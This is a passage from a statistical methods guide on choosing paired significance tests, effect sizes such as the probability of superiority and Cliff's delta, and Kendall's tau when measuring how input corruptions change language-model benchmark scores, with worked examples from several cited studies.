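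The difference came from how the simulations linked the two systems' scores. Ten of the 11 kinds of link treated the systems symmetrically, but the other, called the Tawn copula, could produce skewed differences. For average precision, a common measure of search quality, the signed-rank test's error rate was 15.2% with the Tawn copula and near 5% with the others. The simulations used the Tawn copula only 22% of the time, so most of them satisfied the signed-rank test's assumption, which if anything biased the 2019 study in the test's favour.

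Parapar and colleagues were therefore testing the null hypothesis that the systems do not differ at all, while Urbano's null hypothesis was that they have the same average. The signed-rank test is valid for the first hypothesis but not the second. Parapar and colleagues draw both sets of results from one model, so the labels "first system" and "second system" are interchangeable and the differences must be symmetric. Urbano gives this as a likely reason for their good results.

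The groups disagree less about power. In the 2019 simulations by Urbano and colleagues, the signed-rank test also had slightly more power than the t-test on some measures, including average precision. They attributed this to heavy tails and thought the gain did not justify the extra Type I errors.

### No effect at all, or no effect on average

A robustness study can test either hypothesis. If a corruption has no effect, the clean and corrupted scores for an item are two draws from the same distribution. Either draw could equally have been the clean score, so the item's difference is as likely to be +0.3 as −0.3. This symmetry holds even when scores are bounded or bunched at a few values, so the signed-rank test is valid.

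This argument requires the researcher to score both conditions the same way. Suppose a model solves an item 90% of the time, whether or not the input is corrupted, and the clean score is the average of many attempts while the corrupted score is a single attempt. The clean score will be close to 0.9. The corrupted score will be 1 nine times out of ten, which makes d about +0.1, and 0 otherwise, which makes d about −0.9. On a benchmark made up mostly of such items, the signed-rank test would tend to indicate an improvement even though the corruption had no effect.

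The hypothesis of no effect at all is also less useful than it looks. Almost any change of wording will alter some answers, and a researcher usually wants to know whether the model does worse on average. An invented example shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose a corruption adds a paragraph of background to 100 questions. On 80 of them the extra material helps slightly, and the score rises by 0.05. On the other 20 it misleads the model, and the score falls by 0.20. The mean change is

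(80 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.20)/100 = 0

The gains are the smaller changes, so they occupy ranks 1 to 80 and share a rank of 40.5. The drops share a rank of 90.5. W+ is 80 × 40.5 = 3,240, against an expected value of 2,525. With the tie correction the standard deviation is 271.6, so

z = (3,240 − 2,525)/271.6 = 2.63

and the p-value is 0.0085 in favour of the corrupted condition. The t-test gives t = 0 and a p-value of 1.

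New samples would usually give the same result. If each new item had an 80% chance of gaining 0.05 and a 20% chance of losing 0.20, the signed-rank test would reject in about 74% of samples of 100 items, almost always in favour of the corrupted condition. The t-test would reject in about 6%. The skewness of these differences is −1.5, similar in size to the 90th percentile in Urbano's search data.

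The two tests can even support opposite conclusions. If the 20 drops were 0.50 instead of 0.20, the ranks would be unchanged and the signed-rank test would still favour the corrupted condition (p = 0.0085). But the mean would fall by 0.06, and the t-test would favour the clean condition (p ≈ 0.008).

The signed-rank result here reflects a real effect, since the corruption helps on most items, but it is not evidence that average performance improved. An analyst should decide which question matters before looking at the p-values, and should report the mean difference along with any signed-rank result. If the two have opposite signs, a plot of the differences will usually show why.

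### Right-or-wrong scores

The symmetry problem does not arise with right-or-wrong scores. Each difference is −1, 0 or +1, so if the mean difference is zero, gains and losses are equally likely and the distribution is symmetric. The signed-rank test is therefore valid, but McNemar's test is simpler and gives the same z.

Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The test ignores all the other items and compares b with c:

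(b − c)²/(b + c)

If the corruption has no effect on accuracy, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact version of the test treats each changed item as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. It is just as easy to compute and works for any number of changed items.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the exact version to test whether making a model cheaper to run also made it less accurate. They changed the model and kept the questions the same, but the data have the same form as in a robustness study. In one comparison, they tested Llama 3.3 70B against a version that stored some intermediate results with 8 bits per number instead of 16. Of 20,282 items, 453 went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, a net loss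 of 58 correct answers, or 0.29 percentage points of accuracy.

Accounting for the pairing, the standard error of this drop is 0.14 points, and the exact p-value is 0.025. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.49 points, and the drop would look like noise.

This example is weaker evidence than Kübler and colleagues suggest when they conclude that their tests can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation. The p-value is one-sided, so it counts only splits in the direction of a loss. A two-sided test would double it to 0.0502, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also combined results across benchmarks in two other ways, which gave p-values of 0.046 and 0.076, and their rule reports a degradation if any of the three is below 0.05. They calculate that the error rate of such a rule could be as high as 15%, although it was lower in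 their simulations. Their evidence for a 0.79-point drop in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger, with 1,241 items going from right to wrong, 1,042 going from wrong to right, and a p-value of 0.00002.

A one-sided test is reasonable when only a drop in performance would matter and the researcher chose the direction in advance. Corruptions sometimes improve performance, as the syntactic changes did for five of the 23 models on AMEGA, so a two-sided test is usually better in a robustness study.

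Kübler and colleagues also tested changes that should make no difference in theory, such as running the same model again or on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items still switched between right and wrong, even though the models were set to answer without randomness. In the simple rerun, 163 items went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. Changed items alone are therefore not evidence that a corruption had an effect. McNemar's test checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

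Items that change equally often in both directions make a real drop harder to detect. If N is the number of items, δ the drop in accuracy and f the share of items that change, the expected z is about

δ × √(N/f)

For the same drop in accuracy, a corruption that changes 16% of the answers gives half the z of one that changes 4%. Items that never change add nothing to z, so leaving them out saves money without losing power. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and dropped the items whose outcome was always the same. The remaining 57% of the items contained 86% of the changes later seen in a heavily compressed model. But accuracy on the reduced set no longer estimates accuracy on the full benchmark.

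If a model answers each question several times, the analyst should average the scores for each question, because repeated answers are not separate items. Averaging also turns right-or-wrong scores into graded ones.

### Graded scores

The paired t-test is a good default for comparing averages of a graded score, and it also works for right-or-wrong scores on large benchmarks. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 60 losses and 30 gains, it nearly matches McNemar's test, with t at −3.18 and McNemar's z at −3.16. The t-test is weakest when the sample is small and the differences are strongly skewed. In Urbano's simulations, its error rate reached 18.9% with five differences and a skewness of 5, and was still 9.8% with 50 differences.

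A sign-flip permutation test uses the mean difference but does not assume a normal distribution:

1. Calculate the mean of the differences.
2. Give every difference a random sign, as if a coin toss had decided which score was clean and which was corrupted.
3. Calculate the new mean, and repeat many times.
4. Count how many of the new means are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

If k of m random means are at least as far from zero as the observed mean, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). With 100,000 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

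Kübler and colleagues recommend the sign-flip test for all graded scores and describe its error rate as guaranteed for any sample size. The guarantee covers the hypothesis of no effect at all. Random sign flips are exact only if each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, so an exact test of the mean also needs symmetry. The sign-flip test's large advantage over the signed-rank test is that its errors from skewness shrink as the sample grows. In the example with 80 small gains and 20 larger drops, the observed mean is zero and the sign-flip p-value is 1. In repeated samples of 100 such items, the test would reject about 6% of the time, like the t-test.

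None of these tests can make up for a very small sample. With only six items from the same population, there is a 26% chance that all six are gains. The signed-rank and sign-flip tests would then both give a p-value of 0.031, and the t-test would give an even smaller one, because the sample contains none of the rare drops.

A paired test can gain a lot of power by using the sizes of the differences. Kübler and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by how closely it overlapped with a correct one. A version with 8-bit weights lost about one point. The sign-flip test, which uses these sizes, gave a p-value of 0.0014. Converting the scores to right or wrong at a cut-off of 0.5 gave 0.047, and counting only which version scored higher gave 0.0018. For a version with 4-bit weights, the p-values were 0.00001, 0.042 and 0.023, in the same order. The comparison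 did not include the signed-rank test, so these results do not show how it would compare.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of n differences from the observed ones, with replacement, and calculates the mean. Repeating this many times shows how much the mean varies from sample to sample. To get a p-value, one common version shifts the resampled means so that they centre on zero, then finds the fraction that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. The bootstrap does not require the distribution of differences to be symmetric, but it needs enough data for the sample to resemble the population.

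The evidence on the bootstrap test's error rate is mixed. In the 2019 simulations by Urbano and colleagues, it rejected a true null hypothesis slightly too often, 5.9% of the time with 50 queries, and the excess shrank with more queries. Parapar and colleagues found that it rejected too rarely. Since the t-test is simpler and at least as reliable for a mean, the bootstrap is most useful for other quantities, such as the percentage of above-chance performance that a model keeps.

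### Ratings and preferences

The sign test counts gains and drops and ignores their sizes. It extends McNemar's test to scores with more than two levels, using the same coin-toss calculation. Its null hypothesis is only that gains and drops are equally likely, so it does not assume that the differences are symmetric. In the example with 80 gains and 20 drops, its p-value is about one in a billion. That is strong evidence that gains are more likely than drops, but it does not show whether the mean changed.

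The sign test suits judgements where only the direction is reliable, for example when a judge picks the better of two answers. The choice of test is less clear for ratings on a scale. Several of the textbooks in Urbano's review recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data, where the categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. The statistician William Conover disagrees, because the test ranks differences between scores. An analyst who ranks a fall from 5 to 3 above a fall from 2 to 1 must assume that the first is really larger. That assumption is often plausible for a judge's five-point scale, but the sign test doesn't need it.

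Parapar and colleagues found the sign test among the most powerful tests, but Urbano and colleagues found it consistently the least powerful in their 2019 simulations. This is probably because the sign test counts only the directions of the differences, which works well when an improvement helps on most queries and the sizes vary erratically, but badly when the sizes carry most of the information.

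### Which test to use

All the tests below assume independent pairs.

| Scores | Question | Test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Did accuracy change? | Exact McNemar's test | Average repeated answers first, then treat the scores as graded |
| Graded, 50 or more items | Did the average change? | Paired t-test | Extreme skewness needs several hundred items |
| Graded, fewer than 50 items | Did the average change? | Paired t-test or sign-flip permutation | Rare large drops may be missing from the sample |
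| Graded | Did the corruption have any effect? | Signed-rank or sign-flip permutation | Score both conditions in the same way |
| Graded, symmetric differences with heavy tails | Did scores shift? | Signed-rank | Even mild skewness matters with thousands of items |
| Ratings with evenly spaced categories | Did ratings shift? | Signed-rank with Pratt's method | Needs symmetric differences |
| Ratings or preferences where only direction is reliable | Were gains or drops more common? | Sign test | The average may have moved the other way |
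| One average score per model | Did scores shift across models? | Signed-rank if symmetry is plausible, otherwise paired t-test | Decide before seeing the p-values |
| Any | Did a ratio or another summary change? | Bootstrap | Unreliable in small samples |

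## The probability that a corrupted score exceeds a clean one

Studies often report an effect size alongside the p-value from a paired test. The probability of superiority is a popular choice because readers can understand it without knowing the scale of the scores. But researchers use this name, and several similar ones, for three different probabilities. For the AMEGA scores after the syntactic changes, these are 0.26, 0.46 and 0.13.

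### Three probabilities from the same scores

The paired probability of superiority is the chance that a unit's corrupted score exceeds its own clean score, with ties counted as one half:

P(d > 0) + ½P(d = 0)

The estimate of this probability is the number of gains plus half the number of unchanged scores, all divided by the number of units. On AMEGA, 5 of the 23 models gained, 16 dropped and 2 did not change, which gives (5 + 1)/23, or 0.26. If rounding hid small changes in the two unchanged scores, the value could be as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.30.

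The marginal probability of superiority ignores which scores belong together. It is the chance that a randomly drawn corrupted score X exceeds an independently drawn clean score Y, again with ties counted as one half:

A = P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y)

The estimate compares each of the 23 corrupted scores with each of the 23 clean scores. The corrupted score is higher in 239 of these 529 comparisons, lower in 285 and equal in 5, so A is (239 + 2.5)/529, or 0.46. In 23 of the comparisons, both scores come from the same model. Leaving these out raises A to 0.47.

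Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong introduced this measure in 1992 as the "common-language effect size". *Common-language effect sizes* (Vanhove, 2016) illustrates it with French- and German-speaking learners who take the same English reading test. In this example, it is the chance that a randomly chosen learner from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen learner from the other. The two groups contain different people, so the scores are not paired. In 2000, András Vargha and Harold Delaney published the version that counts ties as one half, which many papers therefore call Vargha and Delaney's A.

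The third probability is the one behind the signed-rank test, the share of positive Walsh averages. It is the chance that two randomly chosen differences have a positive average:

P(d₁ + d₂ > 0) + ½P(d₁ + d₂ = 0)

In a sample, the Walsh share is W+ divided by the sum of all the ranks. It is 30.5/231, or 0.13, without the two unchanged models and 42/276, or 0.15, with them. It can be pictured as the chance that two randomly chosen models would gain points in total.

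The Walsh share is lower than the paired probability because most of the drops were larger than most of the gains. Pairing each of the five gains with each of the 16 drops gives 80 averages, and only 15.5 of these count as positive.

### Why the marginal value looks negligible

An A of 0.46 is close to the neutral value of 0.5, even though more than three times as many models lost points as gained them, because the models' scores differ from one another far more than the syntactic changes moved any one score. The clean scores run from 15.7 to 39.8, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, while the average drop is 0.55 points. GPT-5-mini lost 1.6 points, one of the largest drops, but its corrupted score of 38.0 is still higher than 20 of the 23 clean scores. Most of the 529 comparisons therefore reflect differences between models much more than the effect of the corruption.

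The role of this variation is easiest to see if the scores and differences are normally distributed. Each probability is then Φ(mean change/spread), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The mean change is −0.55 in every case, and only the spread differs:

| Version | Spread | Spread on AMEGA | Normal formula | Counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Standard deviation of the differences, s | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
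| Marginal | √(clean variance + corrupted variance) | 8.2 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Walsh share | s/√2 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The marginal value therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes. Adding very weak and very strong models would move A towards 0.5, even if the corruption lowered their scores as much as the others'. A study of models with similar clean scores would get a value further from 0.5 for the same drop.

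In the results that Kostić and colleagues report, all 23 models scored lower on AMEGA after the synonym changes, so the paired probability and the Walsh share are both 0. The marginal probability, however, is 0.42. A reader who saw only the marginal probability could easily conclude that many models had improved.

### Cliff's delta, the rank-biserial correlation and AUROC

Any of the three probabilities can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1 by doubling it and subtracting 1. For the marginal probability, the result is Cliff's delta:

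Cliff's delta = 2A − 1

This is the share of comparisons in which the corrupted score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. On AMEGA it is (239 − 285)/529, or −0.09.

For the Walsh share, the result is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation:

rank-biserial = 2 × Walsh share − 1

On AMEGA, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is (30.5 − 200.5)/231, or −0.74. Dave Kerby described it in 2014 as a simple difference between favourable and unfavourable evidence, measured by rank sums. The same rescaling turns the paired probability into the share of gains minus the share of drops, which is −0.48.

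The term "rank-biserial correlation" is ambiguous. According to the help page for *rank_biserial*, a function in R's effectsize package, one version is for paired data and another, also called Cliff's delta, is for two independent samples. A "rank-biserial correlation" for the AMEGA scores could therefore be −0.74 or −0.09. The marginal probability has even more names. Rogmann, who wrote an R package for ordinal statistics, lists Vargha and Delaney's A, the area under a curve, and Robert Grissom and John Kim's "probability of superiority" among the measures it computes.

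The marginal probability A equals the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a monitor flags every input whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of corrupted inputs flagged against the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold past a corrupted input's score moves the curve up, and lowering it past a clean input's score moves the curve right. Each step right adds a thin column whose height is the share of corrupted scores above that clean score, and the areas of these columns add up to A.

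When the score measures uncertainty, a probability above 0.5 is often desirable. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, develop image classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty and can decline to answer. They test the classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and examine the effect of corrupting the images. If a corruption makes the digits harder to read, an AUROC near 1 for the uncertainty scores would be excellent.

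The marginal probability, or AUROC, is the right measure for a monitor in use, which receives a single image with no clean copy to compare it with. Suppose clean uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a blur raises every score by 0.05. The paired probability is 1 because every score rises, and this is the relevant value for a researcher studying whether blur affects the model. But the AUROC is only about 0.55, so the score would be almost useless to an engineer trying to detect blurred images.

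### Paired tests with unpaired effect sizes

Studies sometimes report a paired test with an effect size that ignores the pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, present Jury-on-Demand, a system that chooses which language models should grade each text. They measured its agreement with human graders in ten runs, each with a different random split of the data. They compared this agreement with that of simpler methods, using a one-sided signed-rank test and, as the effect size, Cliff's delta.

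One comparison tested Jury-on-Demand against a plain average of all ten judges on the relevance of Yelp review summaries. The p-value was 0.001 and Cliff's delta was 0.34. With ten pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/1,024, which rounds to 0.001, and the next smallest rounds to 0.002, so Jury-on-Demand must have done better in all ten runs. The paired probability and the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation are both 1, but a delta of 0.34 corresponds to an A of only 0.67.

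Variation between runs explains the gap. Agreement with the human graders averaged 0.46 for Jury-on-Demand and 0.42 for the plain average, with standard deviations across runs of 0.06 and 0.04. Some splits were probably harder than others for both methods. The signed-rank test removes that shared variation, but Cliff's delta includes it. Li and colleagues report that 80% of their deltas were medium or large, and cite this as evidence for their system. A paired effect size would have made their case stronger where the two methods' scores rose and fell together across runs.

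In *Can a Domain-Specific Language Improve Program Structure Comprehension of Data Pipelines?*, Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025) had 57 students each read one program in a specialised language and one in Python, and reconstruct the steps of each. For correctness, they report a matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation of 0.55 and a common-language effect size of 0.67. These look inconsistent because doubling 0.67 and subtracting 1 gives 0.34, not 0.55.

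The correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a Walsh share of about 0.78, whereas 0.67 is the marginal probability, which describes a different comparison. The two measures also treat ties differently. Given the smaller rank sum of 183, a correlation of 0.55 implies that 40 of the 57 students had non-zero differences, so the other 17 must have been equally correct in both languages. The correlation leaves out those 17 students, but the marginal probability includes their scores.

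Heltweg and colleagues used Pingouin, a Python statistics library whose signed-rank function returns both effect sizes. The function computes the marginal probability, since its source code subtracts every value of y from every value of x. Its documentation seems to describe the paired probability instead, saying that the method "pairs each observation of x to its y counterpart". The documentation for a related function, compute_effsize, describes the calculation correctly.

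The documentation's example confirms this. It has 12 pairs, with 4 gains, 7 drops and 1 tie, so the paired probability is 4.5/12, or 0.375. The function prints 0.396, which is 57/144, and a user could easily miss such a small difference. The example also shows that the function prints no common-language effect size when the user supplies only the differences, because it needs the original scores. The paired probability could be calculated from the differences alone.

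For paired data, the non-parametric option in R's effectsize package returns the Walsh share. It calculates the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation r and converts it to a probability using (r + 1)/2, the formula given in effectsize's *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*. However, the package's source file, *Cohen's Us and Other Common Language Effect Sizes (CLES)*, describes the paired version as the probability that a difference exceeds a chosen value, normally zero. For the AMEGA scores, Pingouin would print 0.46, while effectsize would print 0.13 or 0.15, depending on how it treats zeros. Most readers would expect a "paired probability of superiority" of 0.26.

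*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a procedure for evaluating language models on software engineering tasks, avoids the mismatch. For independent samples, it recommends the Mann–Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of the signed-rank test, with Cliff's delta. For paired samples with roughly symmetric differences, it recommends the signed-rank test with the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. In both cases, it also recommends a bootstrap confidence interval for the difference in performance.

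This is a good rule for matching the effect size to the test. But for readers who are not statisticians, the paired probability is easier to understand than the rank-biserial correlation, and a count of gains and drops is easier still. The correlation can also be misleading when many scores do not change.

### Ties and right-or-wrong scores

Each tie contributes one half, so ties pull the paired probability towards 0.5. If 91% of items keep the same score, the probability must lie between 0.455 and 0.545, however much the corruption harms the other 9%.

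With right-or-wrong scores, the paired and marginal probabilities are always equal. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong, c the number that go from wrong to right, and N the total. The paired probability is

c/N + ½(N − b − c)/N = ½ + (c − b)/(2N)

The last term is half the change in accuracy. The marginal probability simplifies to the same expression. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 60 losses and 30 gains, both probabilities are 0.485. This is another way to express a fall of 3 percentage points in accuracy, and the accuracies are clearer.

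The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation for these data is (30 − 60)/90, or −0.33, without the 910 unchanged questions and about −0.06 with them. The value of −0.33 correctly describes the 90 questions that changed, but it would badly exaggerate the effect on the whole benchmark.

### Size labels

Heltweg and colleagues call a value of 0.56 small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large, and attribute these labels to Vargha and Delaney. The labels match an older convention for Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the marginal probability is Φ(d/√2), which converts Cohen's three values to 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

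Ortin gives another set of thresholds for Cliff's delta, and the two sets do not agree:

| Label | Cohen's d | Matching A | Matching delta | Usual delta threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.147 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.474 |

An A of 0.65 is a medium effect by Vargha and Delaney's labels, but the equivalent Cliff's delta of 0.30 is small by the usual thresholds. Those thresholds seem to come from a different quantity, Cohen's U₁, the proportion of two distributions that does not overlap. The formula for U₁ in effectsize's documentation gives almost exactly the delta thresholds (0.147, 0.33 and 0.474) for Cohen's three values.

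Both sets of labels were made for the marginal version, where the spread includes the differences between units, so they do not apply to paired measures. For a drop, the value to compare with the thresholds is 1 minus the probability. On AMEGA this is 0.54 for the marginal version, which is below "small", but 0.74 for the paired probability and 0.87 for the Walsh share, which would both be "large". Ortin stresses that the thresholds are only general guidelines and that the importance of an effect depends on the task. In a robustness study, the drop in points or percentage points is a much better measure of importance.

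### Magnitude and averaging

None of the three probabilities measures the size of a drop in points. If every AMEGA difference were ten times as large, the average drop would be 5.5 points instead of 0.55, but the paired probability would still be 0.26 and the Walsh share would still be 0.13. The marginal probability would change, but only because the drops would be larger relative to the differences between models. In the earlier example, where 80 items gain a little and 20 lose four times as much, the paired probability is 0.80 and the average score does not change.

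The values also depend on how much averaging goes into each score. Ortin compared two models by running each many times on all 164 HumanEval coding problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 93.4% of the problems on average, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 82.4%. All 30 of Gemini's runs scored higher than all 67 of Qwen's, so Cliff's delta and A were both 1.

The result is very different for single solutions. A random solution by Gemini passes the tests 11 percentage points more often than one by Qwen, so A is 0.5 plus half of 0.11, or about 0.55. The models are easy to separate by their total scores, even though the advantage is the same, because averaging over 164 problems removes most of the random variation.

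In a robustness study, the paired probability can change with the number of runs averaged into each score, even when the corruption is equally harmful. Suppose the corruption lowers every item's expected score by 1 point, and random variation between runs gives the measured differences a standard deviation of 2. If the differences are normal, the paired probability is Φ(−0.5), or 0.31. Averaging four runs per condition halves the standard deviation and lowers the probability to Φ(−1), or 0.16. Researchers should therefore report what counts as a unit and how many runs each score averages, and readers should not compare these probabilities between studies that differ in either respect.

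### Hand's paradox

The marginal probability does not determine how many units the corruption harmed. It can even point in the opposite direction from the paired probability, as the statistician David Hand showed in 1992. In this invented example, the corrupted scores are 45, 55 and 75 in both cases, but they belong to different items:

| Item | Clean | Corrupted, case 1 | Corrupted, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
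| A | 40 | 45 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Marginal probability | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Paired probability | | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mean change | | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Every item improves in case 1, but two of the three items get worse in case 2. The marginal probability is 6/9 in both cases because it depends only on the two lists of scores. The mean change is also the same in both cases.

Hand was concerned with comparisons of medical treatments. A trial usually gives each patient only one of two treatments, so nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other. Researchers can estimate the marginal probability, but they cannot estimate the share of patients who would benefit without further assumptions. A robustness study avoids this problem because it can score the same item in both conditions. Reporting only the marginal probability discards the information about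 how each item's score changed.

Pairing the scores does not completely remove the problem, because scores also vary randomly between runs. The share of items whose scores drop is therefore not the same as the share that the corruption made harder.

### Item changes that cancel in the average

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. Suppose one corruption makes a model lose 40 correct answers and gain 10 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and another makes it lose 260 and gain 230. In both cases the net loss is 30 answers and the probability of superiority is 0.485. But the first corruption changes the outcome of 5% of the questions, while the second changes 49%. This difference matters to a user who relies on the model for particular kinds of question.

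Kostić and colleagues do not report how many answers switched between correct and incorrect, but their significance marks allow a rough minimum to be estimated. After the syntactic changes, the accuracy of gemma-3-1b-it on MMLU fell by 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant at the 0.05 level under McNemar's test. On about 14,000 questions, this is a net loss of 112 correct answers. McNemar's z is the net loss divided by the square root of the number of switched answers. For z to be below 1.96, at least (112/1.96)², or about 3,270, answers must have switched, which is 23% of the questions, or about 20% after allowing for rounding.

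The result is similar for Gemma-3-4b-it, the next larger model in the same family. It lost 1.3 points, which was significant at the 0.01 level but not at 0.001. This implies that between about 22% and 36% of its outcomes changed. In Kübler and colleagues' reruns on identical questions, fewer than 3% of outcomes changed, so random variation probably explains only a small part of the changes in Gemma-3-4b-it's outcomes.

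Gemma-3-1b-it answered only 38.8% of the clean four-option questions correctly, so it was probably close to guessing on many of them. A small change in wording could easily turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so this result does not mean that the syntactic changes made a fifth of the questions harder. The number of gains and losses is still worth reporting because it shows that the model's answers are much less stable than its accuracy.

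### Confidence intervals and reporting

Each version needs its own confidence interval. The ones below treat the 23 models as independent.

The Wilson interval for a proportion works well for the paired probability in small samples. Counting the two ties as one success gives 6 successes out of 23, and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.46. This interval is slightly too wide because counting each tie as half a success gives less variance than the Wilson formula assumes. Ortin recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong results because the simplest textbook interval is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1.

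For the marginal probability, the interval should take account of the pairing even though the estimate does not:

1. For each model, find the share of clean scores below its corrupted score.
2. Find the share of corrupted scores above its clean score, and add the two shares. Ties count as one half in both steps.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these sums by the square root of the number of models. This is the standard error of A.

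On AMEGA, the sums have a standard deviation of 0.085, so the standard error is 0.085/√23, or 0.018, and the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.49. Treating the clean and corrupted scores as independent samples would widen the interval to about 0.29 to 0.63 and make the data wrongly appear compatible with no change. Pairing narrows the interval this much because a strong model has a high share in the first step and a low share in the second, so the differences between models largely cancel in the sum.

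The effectsize package calculates an interval for the rank-biserial correlation, which can be converted to one for the Walsh share. It uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so the correlation of −0.74 becomes −0.94. The standard error is the correlation's standard deviation under the null hypothesis, which is 0.249 with 21 non-zero differences. Converting back gives an interval from −0.89 to −0.42 for the correlation, or 0.05 to 0.29 for the Walsh share.

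A bootstrap that resamples whole models, each with both of its scores, can give an interval for any of the three. But it fails for the paired probability when every model's score changes in the same direction. All 23 models lost points after the synonym changes, so every resample contains only drops and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval, from 0 to 0.14, is much more sensible.

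In most robustness studies, the paired probability is the best of the three to report, along with the counts behind it and the average change. For the AMEGA scores, a suitable sentence would be:

After the syntactic changes, 16 of 23 models scored lower, 5 scored higher and 2 did not change. The paired probability of superiority was 0.26 (95% CI 0.13 to 0.46), and the mean change was −0.55 points out of 50 (95% CI −0.85 to −0.25).

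If the study needs one of the other versions, the sentence should make the comparison explicit:

> A randomly chosen corrupted score exceeded an independently chosen clean score with probability 0.46 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.49), counting ties as one half. This is the marginal version of the probability, and the confidence interval allows for the pairing of clean and corrupted scores.

> The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation was −0.74 (95% CI −0.89 to −0.42), based on the 21 models whose scores changed.

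## Kendall's tau: whether corruption changes the ranking

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the models, so it stays at 1 if every model's score drops by the same amount. Two models swap places only if the one with the higher clean score drops further than the other by more than the gap between their clean scores.

### Concordant and discordant pairs

Among n systems there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the same system scores higher in both conditions, and discordant if the order reverses. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, the simplest version of the statistic is

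tau-a = (C − D)/N

If there are no ties, C and D add up to N, and the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau)/2. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for decision accuracy. They study developers who train small models on different data sets and use the results to choose the data for a large model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of data sets that rank in the same order for small and large models, so 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Heineman and colleagues report the percentage because it is easier to interpret.

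Even specialists can misread tau. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reports an average tau of 0.88 between rankings of image classifiers and describes it as an 88% chance that a pair is concordant, but the correct figure is 94%.

Tied scores count as neither concordant nor discordant, so they pull tau-a towards zero. Tau-b, which SciPy and R calculate by default, adjusts for this:

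tau-b = (C − D)/√[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

Here T₁ is the number of pairs tied in the clean condition and T₂ is the number tied in the corrupted condition. Suppose four models score 80, 70, 70 and 60 on clean inputs and 75, 68, 66 and 50 on corrupted ones. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is tied in the clean condition. Tau-a is 5/6, or 0.83, and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. Both are below 1 even though no pair reversed order. Studies with many ties should therefore report the counts of concordant, discordant and tied pairs.

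### Six models by hand

These are the six models with the highest clean scores on AMEGA in the study by Kostić and colleagues. The corrupted scores are the clean scores minus the reported drops.

| Model | Clean | After syntactic changes | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 39.8 | 39.1 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.6 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 38.1 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 37.7 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
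| GPT-5-Nano | 37.4 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.3 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

With the rows sorted from highest to lowest clean score, a pair is discordant when the lower row has the higher corrupted score. The syntactic changes produce three discordant pairs. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-235B overtake gemini-2.5-flash, and Qwen3-235B also overtakes GPT-5-Nano. The other 12 pairs keep their order, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60.

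Spearman's rho is the main alternative. It uses the number of places each system moves, m:

rho = 1 − 6Σm²/[n(n² − 1)]

In the syntactic column, gemini-2.5-flash falls two places, Qwen3-235B rises two, and GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5-Nano each move one. The squares of these moves add up to 10, so rho is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. Squaring makes rho more sensitive than tau to a system that moves many places.

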